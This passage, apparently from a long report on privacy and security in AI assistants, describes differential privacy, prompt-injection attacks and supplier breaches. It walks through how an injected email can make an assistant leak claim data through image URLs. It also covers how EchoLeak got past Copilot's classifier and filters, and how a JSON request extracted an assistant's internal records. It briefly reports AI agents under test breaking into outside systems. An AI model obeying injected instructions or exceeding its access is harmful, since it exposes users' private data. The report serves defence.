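| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit far above 100%. The 99.97% limit comes from applying the definition the other way round, to the cases where the attacker says "not a member", and it is so high that the guarantee is practically worthless.

The table shows the worst case, so a model trained at ε = 8 may still resist every known attack. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the usual form of private training protects against someone who holds the weights, whereas most users of a deployed model see only its answers. But the evidence that such a model resists attacks comes from tests, and a better attack could overturn it.

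### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a *gradient* for each one, a list of the changes to the weights that would reduce the loss on that example. It averages the gradients and adjusts the weights. The standard private version, DP-SGD, adds three operations:

1. **Clipping.** The software shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. If the limit is 1 and a strange claim produces a gradient of length 20, the software divides every number in it by 20. No single example can then affect a step by more than the limit.
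2. **Noise.** It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total, in proportion to the clipping limit. The noise hides whether any one gradient was in the sum.
3. **Accounting.** Each step uses up some privacy, so the software tracks the total across the whole of training. Simply adding up the ε of every step gives a valid but very loose total. Better methods follow the loss of privacy more closely and take into account that a given example is absent from most batches.

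Private training takes more computation mainly because of the noise. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights, and its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the settings. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 19,000 times the limit. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 examples can add up to at most 1,000 times the limit, so the noise would be at least 19 times as large. Google instead used batches of about 518,000 passages and trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips.

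Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces the problem. If the insurer trains only 10 million added weights, adding noise of the same strength to each weight produces a noise vector one-tenth as long.

### VaultGemma and the loss of quality

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion, so an attack with a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 7.4% of its training passages.

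Google compared it with Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2 model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

Google describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data mixture. Still, the largest relative loss to Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, as one would expect from privacy, because many facts appear in only a few documents.

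Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that private training also makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products that didn't exist when its original training ended. Then they had it write articles on those products and used another model to check each claim. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of the claims were correct. After private fine-tuning, 33.8% were correct at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, compared with 32.9% for the original model without fine-tuning. At ε = 8, then, the model had learned almost nothing about the new products.

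Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens and so makes wrong ones more likely. A private model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the data. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what the model already knew.

These losses matter less to the insurer, which fine-tunes its model on the style of its letters and gets the facts of each claim from the retrieval store. Private fine-tuning suits this because the style recurs across thousands of claims. Handlers would still need to check the drafts.

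### A passage or a person

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. Even exact copies of a passage count as separate sequences.

The guarantee therefore weakens quickly for a person who appears more than once. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) gives the general rule that the factor e^ε becomes e^(*k*ε) for *k* records. At ε = 2 and a 1% false positive rate, the limit rises from 7.4% for one sequence to 55% for two, and three sequences have no useful limit. A guarantee of this kind would not meaningfully protect a woman with 20 letters in the insurer's file.

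Google gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, against 10.9% for the non-private Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. The researchers did not have VaultGemma's training data and did not compare the results with unseen text, so some of the matches may be good guesses. Even if all the matches were memorised, they wouldn't contradict Google's guarantee, which was not meant to cover repeated text.

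This can be fixed by making the person the unit of protection, so that *D* and *D′* differ by everything one individual contributed. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) calls this the natural goal for documents and conversations, because protecting single items can still reveal a pattern across them. Sinha and McKenna also consider it the better choice wherever data clearly belongs to particular users. Web text rarely does, but the insurer's letters have claim numbers, so its engineers could combine the gradients from all of a claimant's letters and clip the total. The woman with 20 letters would then affect the model no more than someone with one. This requires more noise relative to the data, because a file of 100,000 letters might contain only 30,000 claimants.

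Grouping by claimant leaves out the other people the letters mention. A solicitor who acts in 300 claims appears in the data of 300 people, so the guarantee for each claimant gives the solicitor almost no protection. Witnesses and doctors who appear in several claims have the same problem. To protect all of these people, the insurer has to rely on replacing names and contact details before training.

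## How outsiders make a connected assistant disclose data

Replacing names before fine-tuning keeps them out of the model's weights, but the assistant still needs the real names in the claim files to do its job. An outsider who can't log in to the insurer's systems can try to reach those files through prompt injection. The outsider can do this without using the assistant, by placing instructions somewhere the assistant will read them, such as in an email or on a web page. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection.

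An injection can leak data only if the assistant can access private data, read text from an outsider, and send information out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and notes that similar attacks had already worked against a dozen products.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. A chatbot that reads web pages but holds nothing confidential has nothing to disclose. An assistant that reads only the company's own documents never receives the outsider's instructions. If an assistant cannot send anything out, an injection may cause a wrong answer, but the attacker gets no data. The insurer's assistant meets all three conditions because claims work is largely reading letters from strangers, checking them against confidential files and replying.

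### One email, from arrival to disclosure

Suppose someone posing as a garage emails a claims handler about a repair estimate. Below the figures, the sender adds a paragraph, worded like ordinary office correspondence, asking that any summary include certain details in a specified form. The mail filter finds no virus or suspicious attachment because the message is only text. The handler skims the email and moves on, and no data has leaked yet.

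The retrieval software indexes the email with the rest of the handler's mail. Two days later, the handler asks the assistant which injury claims need a decision this week. The software retrieves two medical reports and the garage's email, which the attacker wrote to mention injuries, claims and decisions. The model receives the handler's question, the medical reports and the attacker's paragraph together.

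If the attack works, the model writes a normal list of claims and adds an image at the end. The image's address points to the attacker's server and includes a claimant's name and diagnosis, since a web address can carry almost any text after the domain name. When the answer appears on the handler's screen, the browser requests the image by sending the whole address to the attacker's server. The server records the request, and the handler sees at most a broken image.

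Every permission check in this example worked. The handler is allowed to read both medical reports, so the assistant is too, and the insurer's logs record a sensible question from an employee. An attacker could also get the data out through the assistant's email tool, a web search that includes the diagnosis, or a link that the handler clicks.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had this weakness until 2025. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it and named it EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak* how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards one at a time.

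Microsoft ran a classifier on incoming text to detect injections. The researchers worded their email as a request to its human recipient and did not mention an AI system, and the classifier did not flag it. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the user could not tell from Copilot's answer where the odd behaviour came from.

Copilot's software also removed outside links from answers, but only if they were written in the usual way. Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, also lets a writer put a label in the sentence and the address at the bottom of the page. The filter missed links in this form, so data could leak if the user clicked one.

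The researchers had Copilot produce an image so that the victim would not need to click anything. The browser blocked the image because Microsoft allowed images only from a list of approved domains. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched a preview of any web address it received. The researchers directed the image request to Teams, which contacted their server and passed on the stolen data. Security researchers call such an attack *zero-click*, although the victim still has to ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email.

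Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said that no attacker had reached users' data this way, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

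Each safeguard checked only form, such as the wording of an email or the notation of a link, and none checked whether text from a private file was about to leave the company. Microsoft had also been warned about this kind of attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The user had to click the link, but the attack was otherwise much the same.

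### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have since broken into several other assistants in similar ways. One attack, ShadowLeak, worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An instruction hidden from view in an email made the feature collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

The security company Varonis found three more flaws in Microsoft's assistants. Microsoft fixed the first, Reprompt, in January 2026. It let the researchers take a user's name, location and details from past chats after one click on a link. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack kept running after the user closed the chat. SearchLeak, published in June, let an attacker take emails, security codes and files from the business version,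 also after one click. It combined prompt injection with two older kinds of web flaw, and The Next Web argues that prompt injection is making such flaws dangerous again. Varonis called SearchLeak critical, but Microsoft scored it 6.5 because the victim had to click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the third attack, CoSnitch, which followed in August, also planted false entries in Copilot's memory. Microsoft has fixed both SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

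Encrypting malicious instructions makes them harder to block, because a filter finds only scrambled characters. Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa put encrypted instructions on a web page, together with the key. When a user asked xAI's Grok to summarise the page, it decrypted the instructions and followed them, sending the user's chats to an address that Utevsky controlled. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) says the attack exposed full chat histories. Adversa told xAI about the attack in June, but it still worked in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). In another 2026 test, LayerX tricked web browsers with built-in AI, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, into leaking credentials (Mascellino, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, 2026).

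All of these were demonstrations by researchers, but the status of the newest case is less clear. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three similar methods, together called ReLeak, on 5 December. The headline mentions hackers and victims, but that doesn't establish that anyone lost data, since Ars Technica also called the researchers behind Reprompt hackers.

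Criminals may be using prompt injection without it appearing in lists of published flaws. These lists consist mostly of demonstrations because researchers publish their successes and thieves don't. The victim may also have no record of the theft. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored only its own computers and network could have missed it.

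### Leaks from the document store

Outsiders who can use a company's assistant can also try to extract documents from its retrieval store by asking questions. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a test of one company's support assistant, which refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its standing instructions. After 130 refusals, El Yadini asked for raw JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, instead of prose. The assistant then returned its internal records, including the documents it had retrieved, its tool calls and the output of its safety classifier. El Yadini then listed the contents of the knowledge base.

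The assistant's rules covered what users might ask but not what it answered, so El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. That is sound advice for internal records, which software can strip from every answer. For documents, it is safer to check permissions before the model receives them.

The larger the store, the more questions an outsider needs to copy it. If it holds 50,000 passages and the software fetches five for each question, copying everything takes at least 10,000 questions, and many more in practice because some passages come up repeatedly. A daily limit on questions therefore protects the store as a whole, but a particular claimant's medical report may still come back on the first try.

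Suppose the insurer adds a chatbot to its website so that claimants can ask about their own claims. Limiting every search to the claimant's claim number keeps passages from other claims from reaching the model. This is more reliable than letting the model search all the claims and instructing it to discuss only that claimant's. The software should take the claim number from the login and ignore any number in the conversation, since a claimant could type someone else's.

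A supplier that serves several insurers from one store has the same problem on a larger scale. If the software separates customers with a label on each passage, one search that omits the label can return another company's documents. A separate store for each insurer removes this danger but costs more to run.

An assistant can also disclose one user's data to another without an attack. To save money, some developers store answers and reuse them for similar questions. Two claimants may both type "How much have you offered me?", and a system that compares only the wording would show the second claimant the first one's settlement offer. The software should keep stored answers separate for each user, or not store any that draw on private files.

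Outsiders can add material to a store as well as extract data from it. A PDF that a claimant uploads stays there until someone deletes it, so a prompt injection inside it can take effect each time a question retrieves the file.

### How often attacks succeed

As with training-data extraction, a low success rate is much less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

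Repeated attacks usually succeed less often than this formula predicts. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The likely reason for the gap is that the 4.7% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. A model may be easy to fool in one situation and very hard to fool in another, where most of the 100 attempts fail for the same reason.

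The success of an attack also depends heavily on the setting. In February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injections, and it builds a benchmark from the attacks that work on many models. In September 2026 Anthropic reported results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 of these attacks. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. Most successes came when the model was operating a computer through its screen. No attack succeeded when it worked only through tools, as the insurer's assistant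 does. Among other developers' models, the best had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 8.5% after 15 attempts on a similar set of 1,810 attacks, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' figures are not strictly comparable because OpenAI tested its model with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its safeguards specific to prompt injection.

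A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, since attackers will write new ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder. On a later version of the benchmark, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Other changes to the test may explain some of the increase, but it shows that a difference of a few percentage points means little.

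Anthropic also had Gray Swan run a harder test with an automated attacker that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. The table shows the results with and without *probes*, which inspect text from tools for injected instructions before the model acts on it. All three models used extended reasoning.

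| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 was the best of Anthropic's models on the fixed benchmark but the worst of these three against the automated attacker. A company choosing a model for its resistance to injection can't assume that the newest or most capable one is safest. The table also shows that the risk is uneven across scenarios. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of success, practically no scenario would have survived 200 attempts, yet nine did.

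This test favoured the attacker, who had practised on the same scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its system, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That is a fair point about an assistant the insurer built for itself, but it is weaker for a product like Copilot. An attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account until an email works, so the victim sees only the final attempt.

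OpenAI's own tests show a similar improvement. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds would fall from 98% to 19%. But OpenAI both trained and tested Astra with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, so Astra may be less resistant to other attack methods.

None of these percentages is the chance that the insurer will lose data, a caution that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also gives about OpenAI's figures. The attacker's email first has to reach a handler, and the software has to retrieve it alongside something worth stealing. But sending an email to 1,000 handlers costs almost nothing. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.1% per handler would again give a 63% chance of at least one leak. Because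 all the handlers use the same model and receive the same text, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the email might work on many of the assistants or none.

### What each defence costs

Training a model to resist injections disrupts users little, and recent results show how effective it can be. Classifiers that look for injections are more disruptive because they also block legitimate mail. An insurer's mail is full of instructions, and a letter asking for a medical report to go to a new address may come from a solicitor who has moved office or from a thief, with identical wording. A classifier strict enough to block the thief's letter will also hold up the solicitor's. David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, since attackers can endlessly reword an attack, and advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

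Filtering retrieval by the user's permissions limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack. An attacker who manipulates one handler's assistant can reach only what that handler is allowed to open, which is still a lot if the insurer has left permissions too broad. The insurer could limit access further by letting the assistant search only the claim on the handler's screen. An injected email could then expose one claimant instead of hundreds, but the handler could no longer ask the assistant which claims need a decision this week.

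David C recommends a stricter rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A garage has no right to search the claims database, so an assistant couldn't search it either while reading the garage's email. This rule works well for sorting incoming mail but is too strict for drafting replies, because the assistant couldn't compare the garage's estimate with the insurer's own file.

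Blocking outgoing links and images closes the route that EchoLeak used. After researchers found a similar flaw in Amazon Q, Amazon's business assistant, the company stopped displaying links in its answers. Users then can't click through to a source. The insurer can mostly avoid this problem by having ordinary software create the links from the list of retrieved documents, so that the model never writes a web address. If the insurer instead allows links to approved domains, it has to check that no approved service fetches other addresses on request, which Teams did. It also has to control the email and web search tools, which can also send data out.

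Human approval works best for rare actions with serious consequences, such as sending a file outside the company, because people who see too many requests approve them automatically. The approval screen also has to show exactly what data will be sent, who will receive it, and the full web address. In the Copilot flaw of 2024, a user who inspected the link would not have seen the stolen data, because its characters were invisible.

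Software should decide when to ask for approval, because a model may not ask at the right moment. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but no prompt injection. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to check with the user cut the rate of data exfiltration from 14.1% to 8.8%. The policy made little difference for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

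Some designs limit what an injection can do even when it fools the model. One of the first was CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A separate model with no tools reads the outside text and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against a set of rules before any tool acts.

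Suppose the handler asks for a summary of the garage's email to be sent to a supervisor. The program finds the email, summarises it and sends the summary to the supervisor. An injection in the email could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't add a step that opens a medical report or change the recipient. The design works less well when the steps depend on the email itself. If the handler types "do whatever the garage needs", the steps can't be set in advance, so the software has to either stop and ask or refuse. Engineers also have to write and update the rules about which data may go where.

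Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule that needs no special software. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing anything or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm from actions such as deleting a file or making a payment.

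The insurer could give up any one of the three abilities:

- **Reading strangers' mail.** The assistant would accept email only from known senders. New claimants would get no help from it, and a thief who had broken into a solicitor's mailbox would still count as a known sender.
- **Reaching private data.** The assistant could answer general questions about how to make a claim, but not draft a reply about a particular injury.
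- **Sending and changing things.** The assistant would read the mail and the claim file and write a draft, which the handler would check and send. Its answers would load no images or links from outside.

Removing the assistant's ability to send suits the insurer best, because handlers already have to check the drafts. The insurer would mainly lose overnight work, when nobody is there to approve anything. To keep that work, it could split the job into two sessions. In the first, a model with no access to claim files would read each email and fill in a form with the claim number, the date and a type of request chosen from a fixed list. In the second, a model with access to the files would receive only the form. The form would need to exclude free text, since an injection could pass through it to the second model.

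Meta allows some one-way changes to an agent's abilities within a session. For example, an agent could search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Meta also says the rule is not sufficient by itself, because a user may confirm a warning without thinking and an injection can still put false information into an answer.

Monitoring can help detect attacks that get through. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed tool calls may reveal the attempt.

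According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder nevertheless suggests that Claude Opus 5 may have solved it for web browsing. In Anthropic's tests of the model as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%, and real attackers can choose which scenario to use.

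David C compares prompt injection today with the early years of database injection. Database injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and became rare only after a decade of leaks led to safer defaults. He doubts that anyone can fix prompt injection as completely, so he advises developers to make it less likely and limit the damage, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. The insurer might accept that risk for claims about dented cars but keep its files on injured children out of any assistant that reads mail from outside.

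## Suppliers, resellers and stolen credentials

An insurer that keeps its most sensitive files away from outside mail still has to send each prompt to a machine that runs the model. Several companies may handle the prompt on the way, and any of them can read, store or lose it. The assistant also needs credentials for the mail and claims systems, and anyone who steals them can take the files without using the model.

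### The route of a prompt

Suppose the claims handler asks again for a summary of the man's back injury. The insurer's gateway passes the prompt to a router, a service that offers many models through one interface and chooses a company to run each request. The router may choose a reseller, which sells access to machines that someone else operates. The prompt then reaches the host, the inference provider that runs the model, and the answer returns the same way.

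Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between companies, but each company decrypts it on arrival and can read the medical report it contains. The router has to read the request to see which model the insurer wants, and then opens a new encrypted connection to the reseller, which does the same.

The insurer has a contract with the router, the router has one with the reseller, and the reseller has one with the host. If the router promises zero data retention, the insurer can hold the router to that promise, but the insurer has no agreement with the host. The request normally carries the insurer's choice of zero retention as a setting, which every company's software has to recognise, obey and pass on. If the reseller's software drops the setting, the host may store the prompt under its ordinary terms, and nobody receives an error message.

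The settings are also easy to misread. OpenRouter, a large router, lets customers restrict a request to hosts with zero retention or exclude hosts that may store data, but it allows storage by default. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that turning off training in the account settings excludes only hosts that train on prompts, so requests can still go to hosts that store prompts without training on them.

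Each additional company that handles a prompt increases the chance of a breach. If four companies handle it and each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.98^4, or about 7.8%.

Some hosts at the end of the route may not be businesses. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes an experiment, published by the SANS Internet Storm Center, in which a researcher put a fake model host on the internet. Automated scanners found it, and it soon appeared in directories of free AI services under the names of popular models. It then received a real coding-agent session, including the conversation history. The developer had probably chosen a free service without knowing who ran it.

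### Two million prompts with planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the largest test so far of what happens to prompts on these routes. HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, is chief research officer at Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems. From July to November 2026, the Dragos team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing its own canaries, or fake secrets.

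The canaries described in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) included access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, passwords, web links and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action. The team put each secret in one prompt and sent that prompt to one provider, so when somebody used a key, the team could look up the prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

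It was still unclear who on the route had read the prompt. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how Dragos mapped the routes. Each request contained a link to an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

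### Thieves inside three hosts

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft began in mid-July. In the largest theft, the attackers took about 200 AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one host during a few short periods in late October. They took every request from those periods, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran.

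Moore infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived at the host. If so, zero data retention could not have protected the prompts, because the setting limits what a host keeps, and the prompts were copied before the host's software stored or discarded them. Some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches were also marked for zero retention.

The attackers tested some keys within hours. They looked for stored files and more credentials, and tried to create new users to keep their access if the owner cancelled the stolen key. Someone used secrets from two of the hosts together from a single rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both. Those hosts were handling real customers' requests at the time, and the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt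 Theft* (2026).

### Resellers who read the traffic

Some sellers on an online marketplace for AI capacity also obtained the planted secrets, without breaking in. The marketplace sends requests to the seller with the lowest price, and these sellers switched on logging and collected the prompts. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, who used a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand.

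One of the keys this person tested had passed through a separate router that was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's customers could not have known that a stranger in France might handle their prompts. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Sellers on such a route can therefore read prompts and change them before they reach the model.

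### Links that a laboratory opened

Moore's post also described an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory whose systems opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests marked for zero retention or no data collection, so the marking gave no visible protection. The same thing happened when Dragos bought the laboratory's models from American hosts, so a customer who chose an American host to keep data out of China might have sent it there anyway.

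Dragos later identified the laboratory as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. MiniMax said on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its security logs and automatically opened some of them. The company has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

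That explanation accounts for much of what Dragos saw. OpenRouter told customers by email that the test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests, according to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. That delay is consistent with a program working through stored links. But even by its own account, MiniMax kept part of prompts whose senders had asked it to keep nothing. A link can be as sensitive as the text around it. If the insurer shares a medical report through a private link that needs no password, anyone with the link can read the report.

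In another case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had included only the link's first eight characters in its complaint to the provider, so it concluded that the person who posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But if the provider was MiniMax, an employee investigating the complaint could have found the full link by searching the security log for those characters. The case proves that somebody kept the link for 24 days, but not that they kept the full prompt.

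MiniMax would find it harder to explain why a program on another company's cloud tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, and why it did so only for prompts sent to the laboratory's models. Checking links for safety doesn't normally require copying a repository.

American companies also kept links. One large provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service.

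### OpenRouter's response, and the limits of the evidence

Three days after Moore's post, OpenRouter said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, notified every customer who might be affected, and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the connections through which providers offer particular models. Some of these endpoints were on Dragos's list, while others lost the label as a precaution. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

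This is a serious response, but it also shows that the label had rested largely on the providers' word, since OpenRouter could not vouch for 125 endpoints once someone had tested a few of them.

Outsiders cannot examine the hosts' own records. Dragos has not named the three hosts that attackers broke into, by 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three it removed, and neither has said whether they are the same companies. Moore infers from the pattern that attackers copied requests on arrival, but this has not been confirmed. Moore's employer also sells security and gains from the attention. However, MiniMax has confirmed that it stored and opened links, and OpenRouter acted on the findings even though doing so hurt its own business somewhat.

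The findings don't give a leak rate either. The couple of hundred keys in the largest theft are about 0.01% of two million prompts, but that share depends on how many prompts Dragos sent to each host and when. The method also detects only people who use the credentials they steal. It would have missed someone who copied prompts to collect medical histories and ignored the passwords.

### What a supplier's credentials open

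The insurer's suppliers may hold some of the credentials for its claims system. Anyone who steals one may gain access to the whole system, rather than to the single claim that a stolen prompt may contain.

The best-known example is the theft of credentials from Drift, a website chatbot owned by the software firm Salesloft. Companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales records and support cases, and Drift held credentials that let it read those records. According to Google's threat intelligence group, attackers used the stolen credentials to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. They then searched the data for passwords, AWS keys and credentials for the data service Snowflake. Customers often paste such things into support cases, so one theft could lead to several more.

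Each customer had approved Drift's access, so the attackers could export data through a trusted application without having to trick the chatbot. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's credentials for Salesforce. Google later found that the attackers had also read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift, and advised customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

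Attackers did something similar in October 2026 to Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October, the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known criminal group had taken billing information and secrets. Later that month, intruders took datasets by attacking a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines.

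The consequences for three customers depended on what each had given Fireworks. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, collects their accounts:

- **Uber** had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to work in. The attacker read drivers' licence data there with Fireworks' valid credentials, and Uber's alerts did not go off. State filings by mid-November counted nearly 7,900 people, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*.
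- **Cursor**, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and they led to a tampered version of a Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace cache.
- **Notion**, a workplace software company, lost transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces. Most could not be tied to a particular customer, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

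Cursor's case had the widest potential reach, because a tampered extension can spread to people who have never dealt with Fireworks. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, AI agents under test also broke into outside systems in 2026, in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that reportedly involved the same testing company.

### Gateways and coding agents

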